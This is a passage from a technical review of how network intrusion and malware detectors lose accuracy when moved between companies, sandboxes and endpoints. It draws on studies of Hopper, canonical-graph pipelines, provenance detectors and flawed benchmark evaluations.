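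Ho and colleagues tested a different use of roles when they compared Hopper with SAL, an earlier detector by Siadati and Memon. SAL looks for logins over rare connections and discards those that match a common pattern, such as an engineer logging in from a laptop in New York to a server in San Francisco. On the Dropbox data, SAL raised 27,927 false alerts in finding the 309 attacks that Hopper found with 3,560. With about as many false alerts as Hopper, SAL found 156 attacks.

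In this test, SAL used only a user's team and type and a machine's type and location. Richer descriptions of roles might have helped. But one simulated attack shows a limit of relying on rarity to detect attacks. The intruder used only connections that legitimate users had made before, including an administrator's occasional login from a shared server to a management machine. SAL would have had to raise more than 14,000 false alerts to flag the attack, while Hopper caught it because the intruder had switched accounts along the way.

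### How layout changes the counts

The same intruder can also leave different traces depending on where connections go and where the company records them. This table uses invented layouts to continue the example of an ordinary laptop that reaches one host and an intruder's laptop that tries to reach eight.

| Layout | Ordinary laptop's count | Intruder's laptop's count |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops connect directly, and every machine keeps logs | 1 | 8 |
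| All connections pass through one proxy, a server that forwards them | 1 | 1 |
| A sensor records only traffic between network segments, and five of the eight hosts share the laptop's segment | 1 | 3 |
| Firewalls between segments block six of the eight attempts, and only successful logins count | 1 | 2 |

In the second layout, the intruder's connections might not change the proxy's count either. If the proxy already reaches 40 servers on behalf of 300 laptops, and the intruder's eight are among them, its count remains 40. If the proxy's own records show which laptop made each request, the company could recover the signal by joining them to its other records. In the fourth layout, the firewalls limit the intruder to a few successful connections, which a detector trained in the first layout would classify as normal.

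Hopper relies on the company for a list of its jump servers, which Ho and colleagues call bastions. It treats a login from a bastion as the start of a new chain and trusts the account name on it. It also raises no alert for a single login from a bastion, or for two logins that only pass through one. These rules suit Dropbox, where bastions require strong authentication, such as a password and a hardware key, at each login and often don't let users open sessions on the bastion itself. At a company where administrators work on a bastion and leave credentials there, an intruder could use those credentials to log in to another machine, and Hopper would trust the account name and raise no alert for that single login.

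Layout also affects how many possible login chains Hopper has to check. Tracing a chain back three steps gives 27 possibilities if three earlier logins could explain each step, and 8,000 if 20 could. Dropbox's network had few long routes. The average shortest path between machines was 2.12 logins, and more than 90% of machines received logins from at most ten others and made logins to at most ten. After filtering, only 138 chains with a possible change of account had more than three logins. Ho and colleagues expect many companies to have similarly flat networks, because most people connect directly to the server they need, but they tested only Dropbox's.

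The Hopper paper also acknowledges that the detector depends on intruders having to switch accounts to reach what they want. Dropbox tries to give employees only the access they need, but at a company where ordinary accounts can reach sensitive servers, an intruder could go straight there with the first stolen password, and Hopper would have no switch to flag.

Hopper links logins that occur within 24 hours of each other because Dropbox ends remote sessions after that time. When Ho and colleagues doubled the limit using the same logs, the detection rate fell from 94.5% to 89.9%, while false alerts stayed at about nine a day. This suggests that Hopper is only modestly sensitive to the setting, but the test did not measure the effect of people at another company staying logged in for longer.

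The other result comes from inside Dropbox, where a script logs in to several servers under an administrator's account when administrators prepare a laptop for a new owner. Hopper filters out these logins using the servers involved, the type of account and a range of addresses that Dropbox reserves for this work. At one remote office the filter missed them, and they produced about 920 false alerts, a quarter of the total. A rule that fails at another office of the same company would probably need checking at every new customer.

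### Graph detectors on new networks

Several studies have tested graph detectors on more than one network, but they usually retrained them for each one. In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on the LANL, OpTC and CIC-IDS2017 datasets and on records from an unnamed enterprise with 18.4 million hosts or addresses. They report that performance declined significantly on CIC-IDS2017 and the enterprise data, even after tuning. They trained the detectors on earlier records from the same dataset they tested on, so the decline shows that the methods suit some networks better than others. It doesn't measure how well a trained model works when it is moved to another network.

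One day of the enterprise's traffic contained 600,000 nodes, 34 times as many as the whole LANL dataset, but even the two most memory-efficient detectors could process only about 70,000. A company might have to split its network to use them, which would remove some of each machine's neighbours and change the graph that the detector learns from.

Some trained graph models also cannot be moved to another company without further work. PIKACHU, one of the five, learns a list of numbers for each machine by following random paths through the graph. Each list belongs to a particular machine, and another company's network doesn't contain those machines.

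Features that describe behaviour are easier to transfer between enterprises. *Lateral Movement Detection Using User Behavioral Analysis* (Kushwaha, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2022) uses features such as how often an account has logged in from the same computer, and whether its owner was already logged in at that computer before a remote login began. The paper puts each LANL user's logins entirely in either the training data or the test data. This tests whether the detector works for new users, but all of them belong to one laboratory, with one network and one set of logging habits. Administrators at a second company who work through a jump server would appear to be logging in remotely from a computer they weren't using, because nobody sits at its keyboard.

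### Two simulated enterprises

Rahman simulates two enterprises and comes closest to a transfer test that changes identifiers and behaviour together. Environment A supplies the training data, and environment B has different fields and identifiers and more varied benign behaviour. Two pipelines each feed 30-minute windows of activity to the same classifier with the same settings.

One pipeline computes counts directly from raw fields, such as the number of different destination names. The other first converts the records into a standard ("canonical") graph of entities, such as users and machines, and the relationships between them, such as "this user authenticates to this host". It then computes features such as the number of hosts reached, how much an entity's neighbourhood in the graph grew, and how rare an action was in the training data. The table shows the results for lateral movement.

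| Pipeline | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 at the best threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fields | A | 0.840 | 0.955 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.955 |
| Raw fields | B | 0.079 | 0.457 | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.660 |
| Canonical | A | 0.236 | 0.955 | 0.378 | 0.382 | 0.772 |
| Canonical | B | 0.941 | 0.348 | 0.508 | 0.821 | 0.991 |

F1 fell from 0.894 to 0.135 with raw fields but rose from 0.378 to 0.508 with canonical entities. Rahman concludes that stable identities and relationships make detection of lateral movement more portable.

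On the home network, A, the canonical pipeline performed much worse than the raw one. The smallest whole numbers that fit the published figures are 22 attack windows, of which each pipeline flagged 21, with 4 false alarms from the raw pipeline and 68 from the canonical one. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because the best one raised the canonical F1 only from 0.378 to 0.382. A company that never moves its detector would be much better off with the raw fields.

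If B had 46 attack windows, the smallest number that fits the results, the raw pipeline flagged 21 of them with about 245 false alarms, and the canonical pipeline flagged 16 with one false alarm. The canonical pipeline therefore missed almost two-thirds of the attack windows at the threshold in use. Reaching the F1 of 0.821 requires a better threshold, which a company could find only with labelled attacks from the new site.

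Strangely, the canonical detector ranked attacks much better at the new site (AUROC 0.991) than at the site where it was trained (0.772). Stable identities can explain why a detector loses little when it moves, but not why it improves. Perhaps the simulated attacks in B stand out more on the canonical features. Rahman does not report results from training and testing each pipeline on B, which would show how easy attacks are to detect there.

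The two pipelines differ in the features they compute as well as in identity resolution. Rahman attributes the gain to stable identities and relationships because both pipelines used the same classifier and training procedure. But measures of rarity and of growth in the graph could help even if the identifiers were poor. An experiment could isolate the effect of identity by computing the same features twice, first with each log's own identifiers and then with the correct person or machine behind each record. A simulation would suit this well because whoever builds it knows which person or machine produced each record.

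### Renaming the fields

Rahman then altered B in three ways, each time renaming or removing fields that the raw pipeline needed. The canonical pipeline received the same altered records, but its adapters, the programs that translate each source into the canonical form, could recognise alternative field names.

| Change to the fields | Raw F1 | Raw AUROC | Canonical F1 | Canonical AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
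| None | 0.135 | 0.660 | 0.316 | 0.690 |
| First | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.664 |
| Second | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.684 |
| Third | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.358 | 0.627 |

The zeros mean that the pipeline failed. An AUROC of 0 would normally mean a perfectly reversed ranking, and a model that gave every window the same score would get 0.5. When Rahman repeated the test on two collections of real logs, the results after each change listed no training or test windows for the raw pipeline, so it had nothing to score.

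Broken parsers are a real problem for companies, but the comparison gives only the canonical pipeline a list of alternative names. An engineer could add the same list to the raw pipeline, which would then presumably return to about 0.135 wherever only a name had changed. The canonical pipeline would also break if a vendor chose a name that its adapters did not know. The test therefore supports keeping a translation layer but provides little evidence about the value of canonical entities.

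A bigger problem is that some figures in the first row differ from the earlier results, although both are for the transfer from A to B with no fields changed. The raw pipeline's figures match exactly, but the canonical pipeline's AUROC is 0.690 here and 0.991 in the earlier results, and its best F1 is 0.356 here and 0.821 there. Rahman does not explain the difference.

The canonical form improves AUROC over raw fields by 0.331 if the higher of these figures is used, but by only 0.030 if the lower one is. In both cases, its F1 at the standard threshold is more than twice the raw pipeline's, so some benefit remains. But until someone repeats the experiment, the near-perfect ranking is not a reliable reason to expect good transfer.

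### The zero-day task

The canonical form didn't help in a second simulated task, the detection of zero-day attacks, meaning previously unseen ones, from network flows.

| Pipeline | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fields | A | 0.131 | 0.640 | 0.217 | 0.728 |
| Raw fields | B | 0.105 | 0.447 | 0.170 | 0.593 |
| Canonical | A | 0.081 | 0.719 | 0.145 | 0.520 |
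| Canonical | B | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.118 | 0.459 |

Rahman reports that several features, including counts of connections and of hosts within two steps, were higher for attacks in A and lower for attacks in B. This is the same reversal as in the administrator example, and B's more varied benign behaviour could have caused it in the same way. Rahman doesn't give the mix of roles in either environment or the size of Δ for each feature, so this explanation is hard to check.

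The canonical detector's AUROC fell from 0.520 to 0.459, but this alone is weak evidence for a reversal because the detector had learned almost nothing to begin with. About 6 to 8% of the windows contained attacks, so flagging every window would give an F1 between 0.11 and 0.15, the same range as the canonical detector's scores. The raw pipeline did better in both environments, though not well in either.

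Rahman argues that the two tasks differ because lateral movement detection depends on who connects to whom, which the canonical form preserves, while zero-day detection depends on the overall shape of the network's activity, which differs between sites. The role-mix example makes the explanation for zero-day detection plausible. But the lateral movement features also include the number of hosts an account reaches, and what that number indicates could reverse at a company with more administrators. Two simulated tasks cannot show that one kind of detection is safe from this problem.

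### Recorded data

Rahman also used recordings from a DARPA exercise, training the detector on data from one recording system, CADETS, and testing it on data from another, TRACE. After conversion to the canonical form, both datasets contained nearly all the expected information. The detector gave each 30-minute window a novelty score based on its processes, files and network connections. On CADETS, 74 of 181 windows scored above a threshold of 3.972, while on TRACE none of the 16 windows did, and the highest score was 3.879.

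If TRACE windows had the same 41% chance of passing the threshold, and were independent, all 16 would fail only about once in 4,500 tries. Neighbouring windows are usually alike, so the true odds are less extreme, but the scores probably shifted. The recording system and the activity on the machines changed together, so it is unclear which caused the shift. Rahman used the threshold to decide which windows to label as positive, so TRACE had no positives to evaluate, and the result does not show that the detector missed any attacks.

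The tests on the two collections of real Windows logs had a similar shortage. Their labels came from rules that looked for sequences resembling lateral movement, and no test had more than ten positive windows. In the transfer tests without altered fields, the results were:

| Log collection | Pipeline | Positive test windows | Benign test windows | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk attack data | Raw fields | 1 | 125 | 0.000 | 0.640 |
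| Splunk attack data | Canonical | 3 | 58 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| OTRF Security-Datasets | Raw fields | 2 | 143 | 0.057 | 0.864 |
| OTRF Security-Datasets | Canonical | 5 | 103 | 0.154 | 0.738 |

The raw pipeline has the higher AUROC on both collections, the opposite of the simulated result for lateral movement. With a single positive window, however, AUROC is the share of benign windows that score below it. The two pipelines also produced different sets of windows from the same logs, so their scores are not directly comparable. Rahman presents these runs as a check that the software works on real logs and makes no claim from them about transfer between companies.

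## Measurements on company machines

The real logs in Rahman's tests contained too few attacks to measure a loss of accuracy. Two other studies used data from computers that people were working on. Xiao and colleagues tested detectors that read provenance graphs, using records from two security services at a large technology company. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested malware detectors on programs that ran on customers' computers in more than 100 countries. Both studies found that detectors did much worse when their training data came from elsewhere, which was usually a sandbox (an isolated machine for running experiments or suspicious programs) and never a second company.

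### Provenance detectors on other machines

The services in the Xiao study cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux cloud servers, but the transfer tests used only three machines: a Windows sandbox, a Linux sandbox and one real user's Windows computer. In each sandbox, the researchers collected training data while the system started up, then ran an attack in which malware installed a backdoor. They trained and tested five published detectors ten times each at default settings. The table shows the average AUROC.

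| Training data | Test data | Magic | Flash | Orthrus | Kairos | Nodlink | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Real user's Windows computer | Windows sandbox | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Linux sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Linux sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
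| Windows sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

On the Windows test, the mean fell by 26.77 points when the training data came from the real user's computer and by 38.03 points when it came from Linux. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these detectors have poor portability.

The 26.77-point difference combines the effects of changing computers and of replacing an almost idle machine with a busy one. The sandbox had done little except start up, so almost anything the attacker did was new to a detector trained there. The real user, like the attacker, had opened network connections and downloaded files, which made the attack look more ordinary. Separating the two effects would have required training on one employee's computer and testing on another's.

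The Linux results are harder to explain by poor portability alone. On the Linux test, detectors trained on Windows averaged 0.64, while those trained on Linux averaged 0.51. Four of the five detectors did better when trained on Windows. The exception, Nodlink, scored 0.85 when trained on Linux and 0.52 when trained on Windows, probably because the command lines and file names it relies on differ greatly between the two systems.

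Matching the training data to the test machine added an average of 12 points across both tests, while training on Windows data instead of Linux data added 26. The quality of the training data seems to have mattered more than whether its platform matched the test machine's. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the Linux data had too little variety, since most of it recorded processes starting and stopping, while the Windows data was more balanced.

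But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the real user's data was more varied than the Windows sandbox's and made four of the five detectors worse. More varied training data may help a detector recognise benign activity, but it may also include the kind of activity an attacker relies on. One attack on each platform is too few to tell which effect would usually be larger. The ten repetitions show how much training varies by chance, but not how results would vary across attacks.

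An AUROC near 0.5 also does not show how a detector failed. Orthrus's AUROC of 0.19 on Linux means that it usually ranked benign nodes as more suspicious than malicious ones. Flash, trained on Windows, had an AUROC of 0.93 on Linux, but at its default threshold it found only about 2 of the 842 malicious nodes and flagged 30 benign ones. Recalibration might help Flash here, but it would do little for Magic, which had an AUROC of 0.66 when moved from Linux to Windows and flagged 93% of malicious nodes and 99% of benign ones.

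Kairos's published false-positive rates need correcting before they can be compared with the others. The paper gives a rate of 47% for the move from Linux to Windows, but its calculation counts all 23,491 benign nodes as correctly passed, including the 20,877 that Kairos flagged, and then adds those 20,877 to the total again. The counts imply a rate of about 89%, while Kairos flagged 66% of malicious nodes. The error does not affect AUROC.

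To explain when Magic works, Xiao and colleagues counted the types of neighbours and links within two steps of each node and measured how far these counts were from those in the training data. They divided the average distance of malicious nodes by that of benign ones. After removing one outlier, they found a correlation of 0.71 between this ratio and Magic's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, across their datasets and DARPA's. Magic's performance can therefore suffer little on a new machine that differs greatly from the training data, as long as the attack differs even more. Calculating the ratio, like calculating Rahman's Δ, requires labelled attacks.

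### Two real attacks

Some of the poor results on company machines came from detectors that had not been moved. In the cryptocurrency-mining attack mentioned earlier, intruders guessed weak database passwords and took over more than 2,000 cloud servers. Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on four days of logs from one affected server and tested them on the same server's logs from the first day of the attack. The mean AUROC was only 0.61, or 0.53 excluding Nodlink.

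Nodlink scored 0.92 because the attackers had encoded their commands in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, and such command lines were rare on that server. They would be a much weaker sign of an attack at a company whose administrators routinely encode their own scripts. Even in this test, Nodlink flagged 18.5% of benign processes.

The other attack provides the study's only test of moving detectors from a sandbox to a real user's computer. An intruder was already stealing information from that computer before anyone installed a detector, so its training logs contained malicious activity. The researchers trained the detectors on four days of these logs and, separately for comparison, on logs from the Windows sandbox.

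| Detector | AUROC, trained on own logs | AUROC, trained on sandbox | False-positive rate, own logs | False-positive rate, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.42 | 0.45 | 35% | 78% |
| Flash | 0.49 | 0.43 | 30% | 39% |
| Orthrus | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Kairos | 0.48 | 0.57 | 26% | 95% |
| Nodlink | 0.94 | 0.55 | 13% | 75% |

The mean AUROC fell by only 4 points, from 0.57 to 0.53, much less than in the sandbox tests. Four of the detectors were close to guessing even with the computer's own logs, so they had little accuracy to lose, and the small drop isn't evidence that they transferred well. Nodlink started out more accurate but lost nearly all of its accuracy above chance, and its false alarms rose from about 1,500 to 9,100.

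Nodlink's success with the contaminated logs is encouraging for anomaly detectors that learn at each customer. The intruder's activity made up so little of the training data that it still looked unusual. An intruder who was more active during training might not have stood out.

### Rare, unknown and renamed activity

False alarms were also common on a Windows computer that had no known attack and whose user ran new programs and contacted new addresses every day. The detectors trained on one day of the computer's logs and processed the following week's logs. Orthrus flagged less than 1% of benign nodes and Kairos less than 12%, but the other three flagged more than 23%.

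Xiao and colleagues traced the false alarms to three causes:

- Rare activity, which was in the training data but too seldom to look normal. It caused about half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash. For example, a Windows process ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and each script became a false alarm.
- Unknown activity, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting.
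- Renamed activity, where behaviour stayed the same but file names, command-line settings or addresses changed. This caused most of Nodlink's false alarms.

All three would probably be more common at a new company, where most local programs and addresses are absent from the training data. The researchers calculated the share of each process's log entries that had no match in earlier data, which gives a rough measure of how much new activity a detector faces even on one machine. In a widely used set of DARPA recordings, this share was below 20% for over 96% of processes. On a real computer, it was below 20% for only about 65% of processes, and for about a fifth, every entry was new.

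To reduce the false alarms, they grouped similar processes. Each process gets a list of numbers, one for every file, process or network connection that it might use. The number is

uses × log(*N* / *n*)

where *uses* is how often the process used that object, *N* is the number of processes and *n* is how many of them used it. An object that every process uses gets zero, because log 1 is zero, so the list emphasises what is distinctive about each process. An algorithm called Louvain then groups processes with similar lists, and the method dismisses any group of more than 20 as false alarms.

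Nodlink's false-positive rate fell from about 25% to about 10%. There were a third as many groups as false alarms, so an analyst who examined one process from each group would have two-thirds less work.

This computer had no attacks, so the results do not show how many the method would dismiss. The cryptocurrency attack suggests that the risk of dismissing real attacks is serious. The malicious nodes that Nodlink flagged there came from only 112 programs, with an average of 244 runs each. If runs of the same program behaved alike, many would fall into groups far larger than 20, and the method would remove them from the alerts. Using the groups to organise an analyst's work seems safer than deleting the large ones.

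### Malware detectors outside the sandbox

Kaya and colleagues had many more attacks to work with. Their detectors use a program's trace, which records the files, registry keys and processes the program created while it ran, along with a few similar actions. Vendors and researchers usually collect traces by running known programs in a sandbox, but a deployed detector has to classify a program from what it does on a customer's computer, or endpoint.

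The endpoint data comes from one antivirus vendor and covers January to July 2018. It contains about a million traces from 25,000 benign programs and 900 pieces of malware, none of which the vendor's earlier checks had classified. For comparison, the researchers gathered traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones. The table shows the simplest of their three models, which counts pairs of neighbouring terms in a trace and usually did best on endpoints.

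| Training data | Test data | Malware detected at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1 | 95.0% | 0.991 |
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 2 | 70.4% | 0.949 |
| Sandbox 1 | Endpoints | 16.7% | 0.784 |
| Sandbox 2 | Endpoints | 17.3% | 0.746 |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 0.875 |

The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of the benign programs in the test data. The table therefore shows results after ideal recalibration. A vendor that kept its sandbox threshold could also have a very different false-positive rate.

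The endpoint figures are also somewhat inflated. The test set had only about 400 pieces of malware, too few to set some aside for choosing among models, so the researchers averaged the 20 models that did best on the test set itself. When they chose models by their results on Sandbox 1, as a developer without endpoint data might, detection on endpoints fell from 16.7% to 11.2%. Choosing by results on the other sandbox raised it to 13.9%, an easy improvement for anyone with access to two sandboxes.

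This kind of research still routinely uses sandbox traces. *Trident* (2026), which uses large language models to detect malware, trains and tests on sandbox reports for about 91,000 programs.

### Harder samples

Much of the drop comes from differences in the programs rather than in where they ran. An antivirus product first checks a program against lists of known files and signatures, then examines its code, and uses the behavioural detector only if the earlier checks are inconclusive. The easy cases therefore never reach the detector. Malware from no known family, which is especially hard to detect, made up 23.8% of the endpoint malware but only 4.8% of the sandbox malware.

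Kaya and colleagues measured this effect by resampling the sandbox test so that each malware family was as common as on endpoints. We can use their results to divide the drop into steps. It starts at 93.2% instead of 95.0% because these are the models that did best on endpoints.

| Training and test data | Malware detected | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to sandbox | 93.2% | |
| Sandbox to sandbox, with the endpoint mix of malware | 63.2% | −30.0 |
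| Endpoint to endpoint | 49.5% | −13.7 |
| Sandbox to endpoint | 16.7% | −32.8 |

Harder malware accounts for 30 of the 76.5 points lost between the first and last rows, or about two-fifths, and for about two-thirds of the gap between the sandbox and endpoint-to-endpoint results.

The 30-point figure may be too low, because resampling changed the mix of malware but not the benign programs, which were also harder to classify on endpoints. Nearly 8% of the benign programs came from Microsoft, and almost all of these were updates to its antivirus software, which make sensitive changes to a computer. When these updates were the only benign programs in the test, the endpoint-trained model's AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.626.

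This effect could give two companies different detection rates even if they buy the same behavioural detector. If one company's email filter removes most ordinary malware and the other's doesn't, the detector at the first company will have a lower detection rate, because mostly difficult samples reach it. Its staff may still be safer, so comparing the two rates could give the wrong impression of which company is better protected.

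### Changed behaviour and misleading clues

The last step in the table, 32.8 points, is the loss from training on sandbox traces instead of endpoint traces. Changed behaviour explains only part of it, because the endpoint training data also contained a more suitable mix of malware. But the endpoint data had only about 500 pieces of malware, compared with 46,000 from Sandbox 1, so the measured loss probably understates the true one.

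Programs behaved differently in the two settings. The researchers compared traces by how much space compressing them together saves, on a scale from 0 (nearly identical) to 1 (unrelated).

| Program | Two traces from Sandbox 1 | Two endpoint traces | One from Sandbox 1, one from an endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry ransomware | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Emotet malware | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Opera web browser software | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

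Opera's traces varied almost as much between customers' computers as between a customer's computer and a sandbox. A launcher for the game platform Roblox shows why. On customers' computers, it either downloaded updates or started a game. In one sandbox it downloaded updates, and in the other it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. Neither sandbox had a user to start a game, so a detector trained on sandbox traces had no example of that behaviour.

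Sandboxes also supply clues that are misleading elsewhere. In Sandbox 1, 9% of programs interacted with Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, and all of them were malware. The sandbox's Chinese operator had probably installed the browser, and some malware spreads by attaching itself to whatever programs it finds. On endpoints, 0.2% of programs interacted with the browser, and none were malware. The American sandbox had similar clues involving Spotify and Python. The researchers found more than 100 such clues in all, and each is an example of concept shift.

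Trace length is a subtler example. Some malware stops when it detects a sandbox, so very short sandbox traces are usually malicious. The models learned this pattern, but short traces on endpoints were no more likely to be malware than longer ones. Among nine families that seemed to avoid the sandbox, the model detected 89.8% of samples in the sandbox and 20.4% on endpoints. For 21 other families, the figures were 83.0% and 23.3%. The endpoint difference is weak evidence, because the nine families had only 49 endpoint samples.

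Kaya and colleagues did not remove these clues one at a time and retrain, so the 32.8 points cannot be divided further. The 13.7 points between the second and third rows cannot be divided either, and they include the effects of variation between customers' computers, harder benign programs, wrong labels and the small training set.

### Why the remedies gained little

Of the remedies tested, the best combinations raised detection from 16.7% to 21.6% with sandbox training and from 49.5% to 51.8% with endpoint training. The test included about 400 pieces of malware, so these gains amount to roughly 20 and 9 more detections.

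For sandbox training, most of the gain came from resampling the training data to match the mix of malware families on endpoints, which raised detection to 20.0%. This requires knowing the mix at the target. Giving every family equal weight doesn't, but it reduced detection to 15.9%, partly because the data had more than 600 families, some with unreliable labels.

The rest came from invariant learning, which here penalised the model for representing traces of the same program from the two sandboxes differently. This trained the model to ignore clues that appeared in only one sandbox. The method worked as intended, since a classifier's accuracy at identifying which sandbox a trace came from fell from 94% to 74%. But the gain was only 1.6 points, and the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test results. Comparing two sandboxes also cannot teach a model about a game launch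 that neither recorded, or about malware that did nothing in either.

Labels were part of the problem in endpoint training. The researchers had labelled a program as malware if more than five antivirus engines flagged it, which mislabelled 6 of 19 Roblox programs in the training data. They replaced this rule with a score of (*d*/20)^0.75, capped at 1, where *d* is the number of engines that flag the program. A program flagged by six engines then gets a label of 0.41 instead of 1. This change raised detection by 1.1 points, and invariant learning with traces from different customers' computers added another 1.2 points.

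Filtering out unfamiliar traces worked no better. A filter set to reject 15% of Sandbox 1's traces rejected 68% of endpoint malware, and the model detected only 25.6% of the remaining malware.

More endpoint data helped more than any of these methods. In a separate experiment, detection rose from 35% to 41% and then 46% as the researchers trained on a quarter, half and all of the endpoint programs. Using traces from several computers raised detection from 43.0% with one trace per program to 49.5% with four, but using 16 added almost nothing more. A vendor with more customers would therefore probably do better than 49%, but Kaya and colleagues doubt that it would reach the sandbox figure. A vendor with only a little endpoint data can retrain the final layer of a sandbox-trained model, which gained 3 to 5 points over training from scratch.

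### How far to trust the starting scores

The provenance detectors had excellent published results before anyone tested them on company machines, so their scores there look like a steep drop. Two recent audits suggest that some of the original results were too high.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined the released code of nine systems, including all five in the Xiao study. One of the others, ThreaTrace, reports a precision of 93.8% on a DARPA recording named CADETS. Only 7 of its 994 alarms were for nodes on ThreaTrace's own list of malicious nodes. The scoring program ignores a false alarm within two links of a malicious node, and counts a missed malicious node as found if it is within two links of a detected one. The 93.8% is therefore not the share of alarms that are correct, though an alarm near an attack may well help an analyst.

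Flash uses the same scoring rule. Magic doesn't, but its precision depends heavily on which list of malicious nodes is used. Its 13,575 alarms on CADETS have a precision of 94.4% with ThreaTrace's list and 0.06% with the list that Orthrus uses. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, because ThreaTrace's list covers 3.6% of nodes and the Orthrus list only 0.013%. The audit does not establish which list is right.

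Some developers also used the test attacks to choose which version of their detector to report. Training produces a series of saved models, and Orthrus's code selects one by its test results. Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies each of Orthrus and a simpler detector, Velox, on two recordings, and compared this practice with always taking the last saved model. They used a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector finds at least part of every attack with few false alarms. Taking the last model, which requires no test labels, lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33. For example, Orthrus's average on CADETS fell from 0.53 to 0.28.

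Magic's code sets its threshold using the test results, and Kairos uses daily cutoffs with no explanation of how they were set. Nodlink's threshold comes from benign training data, but its developers chose other settings using DARPA results.

These problems affect comparisons with published scores more than the drops that Xiao and colleagues measured, whose baselines come from new tests in their own sandboxes. Magic's choice of threshold cannot change its AUROC, but Orthrus's AUROC could depend on which saved model it chooses. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they turned that selection step off. If they left it on, Orthrus's results would be too high in every row of the table, by unknown amounts that may differ between rows.

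Even an honestly chosen threshold can cause many false alarms at a new site if it was set on too few benign validation nodes. Many of these detectors use the highest score among *N* benign validation nodes as their threshold. If benign scores at the new site follow the same distribution, each benign node there has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of exceeding it. A site with 300,000 benign nodes would then expect about 3 false alarms with 100,000 validation nodes, but about 300 with 1,000. When Moon and colleagues shrank one model's validation data and changed nothing else, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. A company that calibrates a detector on too little data could easily blame the resulting false alarms on differences between sites.

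The audit also found that a programming error gave Velox information about how busy each node was, although it is meant to use only the node's own attributes. The error multiplied these attributes by 1 + 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of times the node received a connection or other action in a batch of events. In a version that used only node types, correcting the error reduced the average score from 0.22 to 0.001 on CADETS and from 0.65 to 0.0005 on another recording, THEIA. How busy a node is depends on the company's mix of roles and network layout, so a hidden dependence on it could cause a loss of accuracy at a new site that nobody would think to look for.

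Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, asked how much these benchmarks require a detector to learn. They compared four learned detectors, including one of their own, with a list of every program name and path in the training data. They used the list to flag any process that wasn't on it. They set the learned detectors' thresholds without using the test data.

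| DARPA recording | F1 of the list | Best F1 of a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| TRACE | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| THEIA | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The list scored highest on all four recordings, though none of the scores is good. On TRACE, Magic had an AUROC of 0.997 but found no attack processes at its threshold. The thresholds were deliberately strict, and on THEIA a lower one would have raised the F1 of the researchers' own detector to 0.623, well above the list's. On the other three recordings, the data may contain too little information for a better model to improve the results. In FiveDirections, only 3.1% of processes have a command line. In TRACE, 59% of events refer to something that the usual graph of processes, files and connections leaves out.

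A detector that relies on a list of familiar names would transfer very poorly to a new company, because the list would include none of that company's own programs. If a learned detector gets its benchmark score by flagging unfamiliar names, it will have the same weakness. Nodlink's false alarms from renamed activity fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

Researchers have paid little attention to the benign part of the data. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually check whether the attacks in a benchmark are realistic, although attacks make up only a small percentage of the logs. To test distribution shift, Guerra and colleagues recommend recording several documented kinds of benign workload. The final test would then include one period that resembles the training data and another that doesn't,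 with attacks in both.

### Separating the causes

Company data has realistic users and attackers, but a researcher can't change one thing about a company at a time. Two real computers may differ in their software, the user's job, the network and the attack all at once. Xiao and colleagues' data comes from one organisation. Kaya and colleagues' data comes from many homes and businesses, but they did not keep any company's computers out of the training data, so the 49.5% was not measured on an unfamiliar company.

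Field data also leaves out attacks that nobody found. Xiao and colleagues used a rule-based detector to find the real attacks in their data, and analysts then traced them by hand. An intrusion that no rule caught would be missing from the tests or would count as benign activity. If one company's rules are better than another's, the same learned detector could appear to have a different detection rate at each.

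A better test would be to stage the same attack at two companies, train a detector at each, and test both detectors at both companies. The four results would show whether a detector did badly because it had moved, because its training data was poor, or because the attack was harder to see at the target. Xiao and colleagues' Windows and Linux results have this form, except that the attacks differed. Researchers could then pass one company's raw logs through the other's parser to measure the effect of the parser alone.

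Privacy is the main obstacle, and neither study could release its endpoint logs. Kaya and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to run other researchers' detectors on the private data and send back the results. Two companies that did the same could produce all four results without sharing their logs.

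## Evidence from security teams and services with many customers

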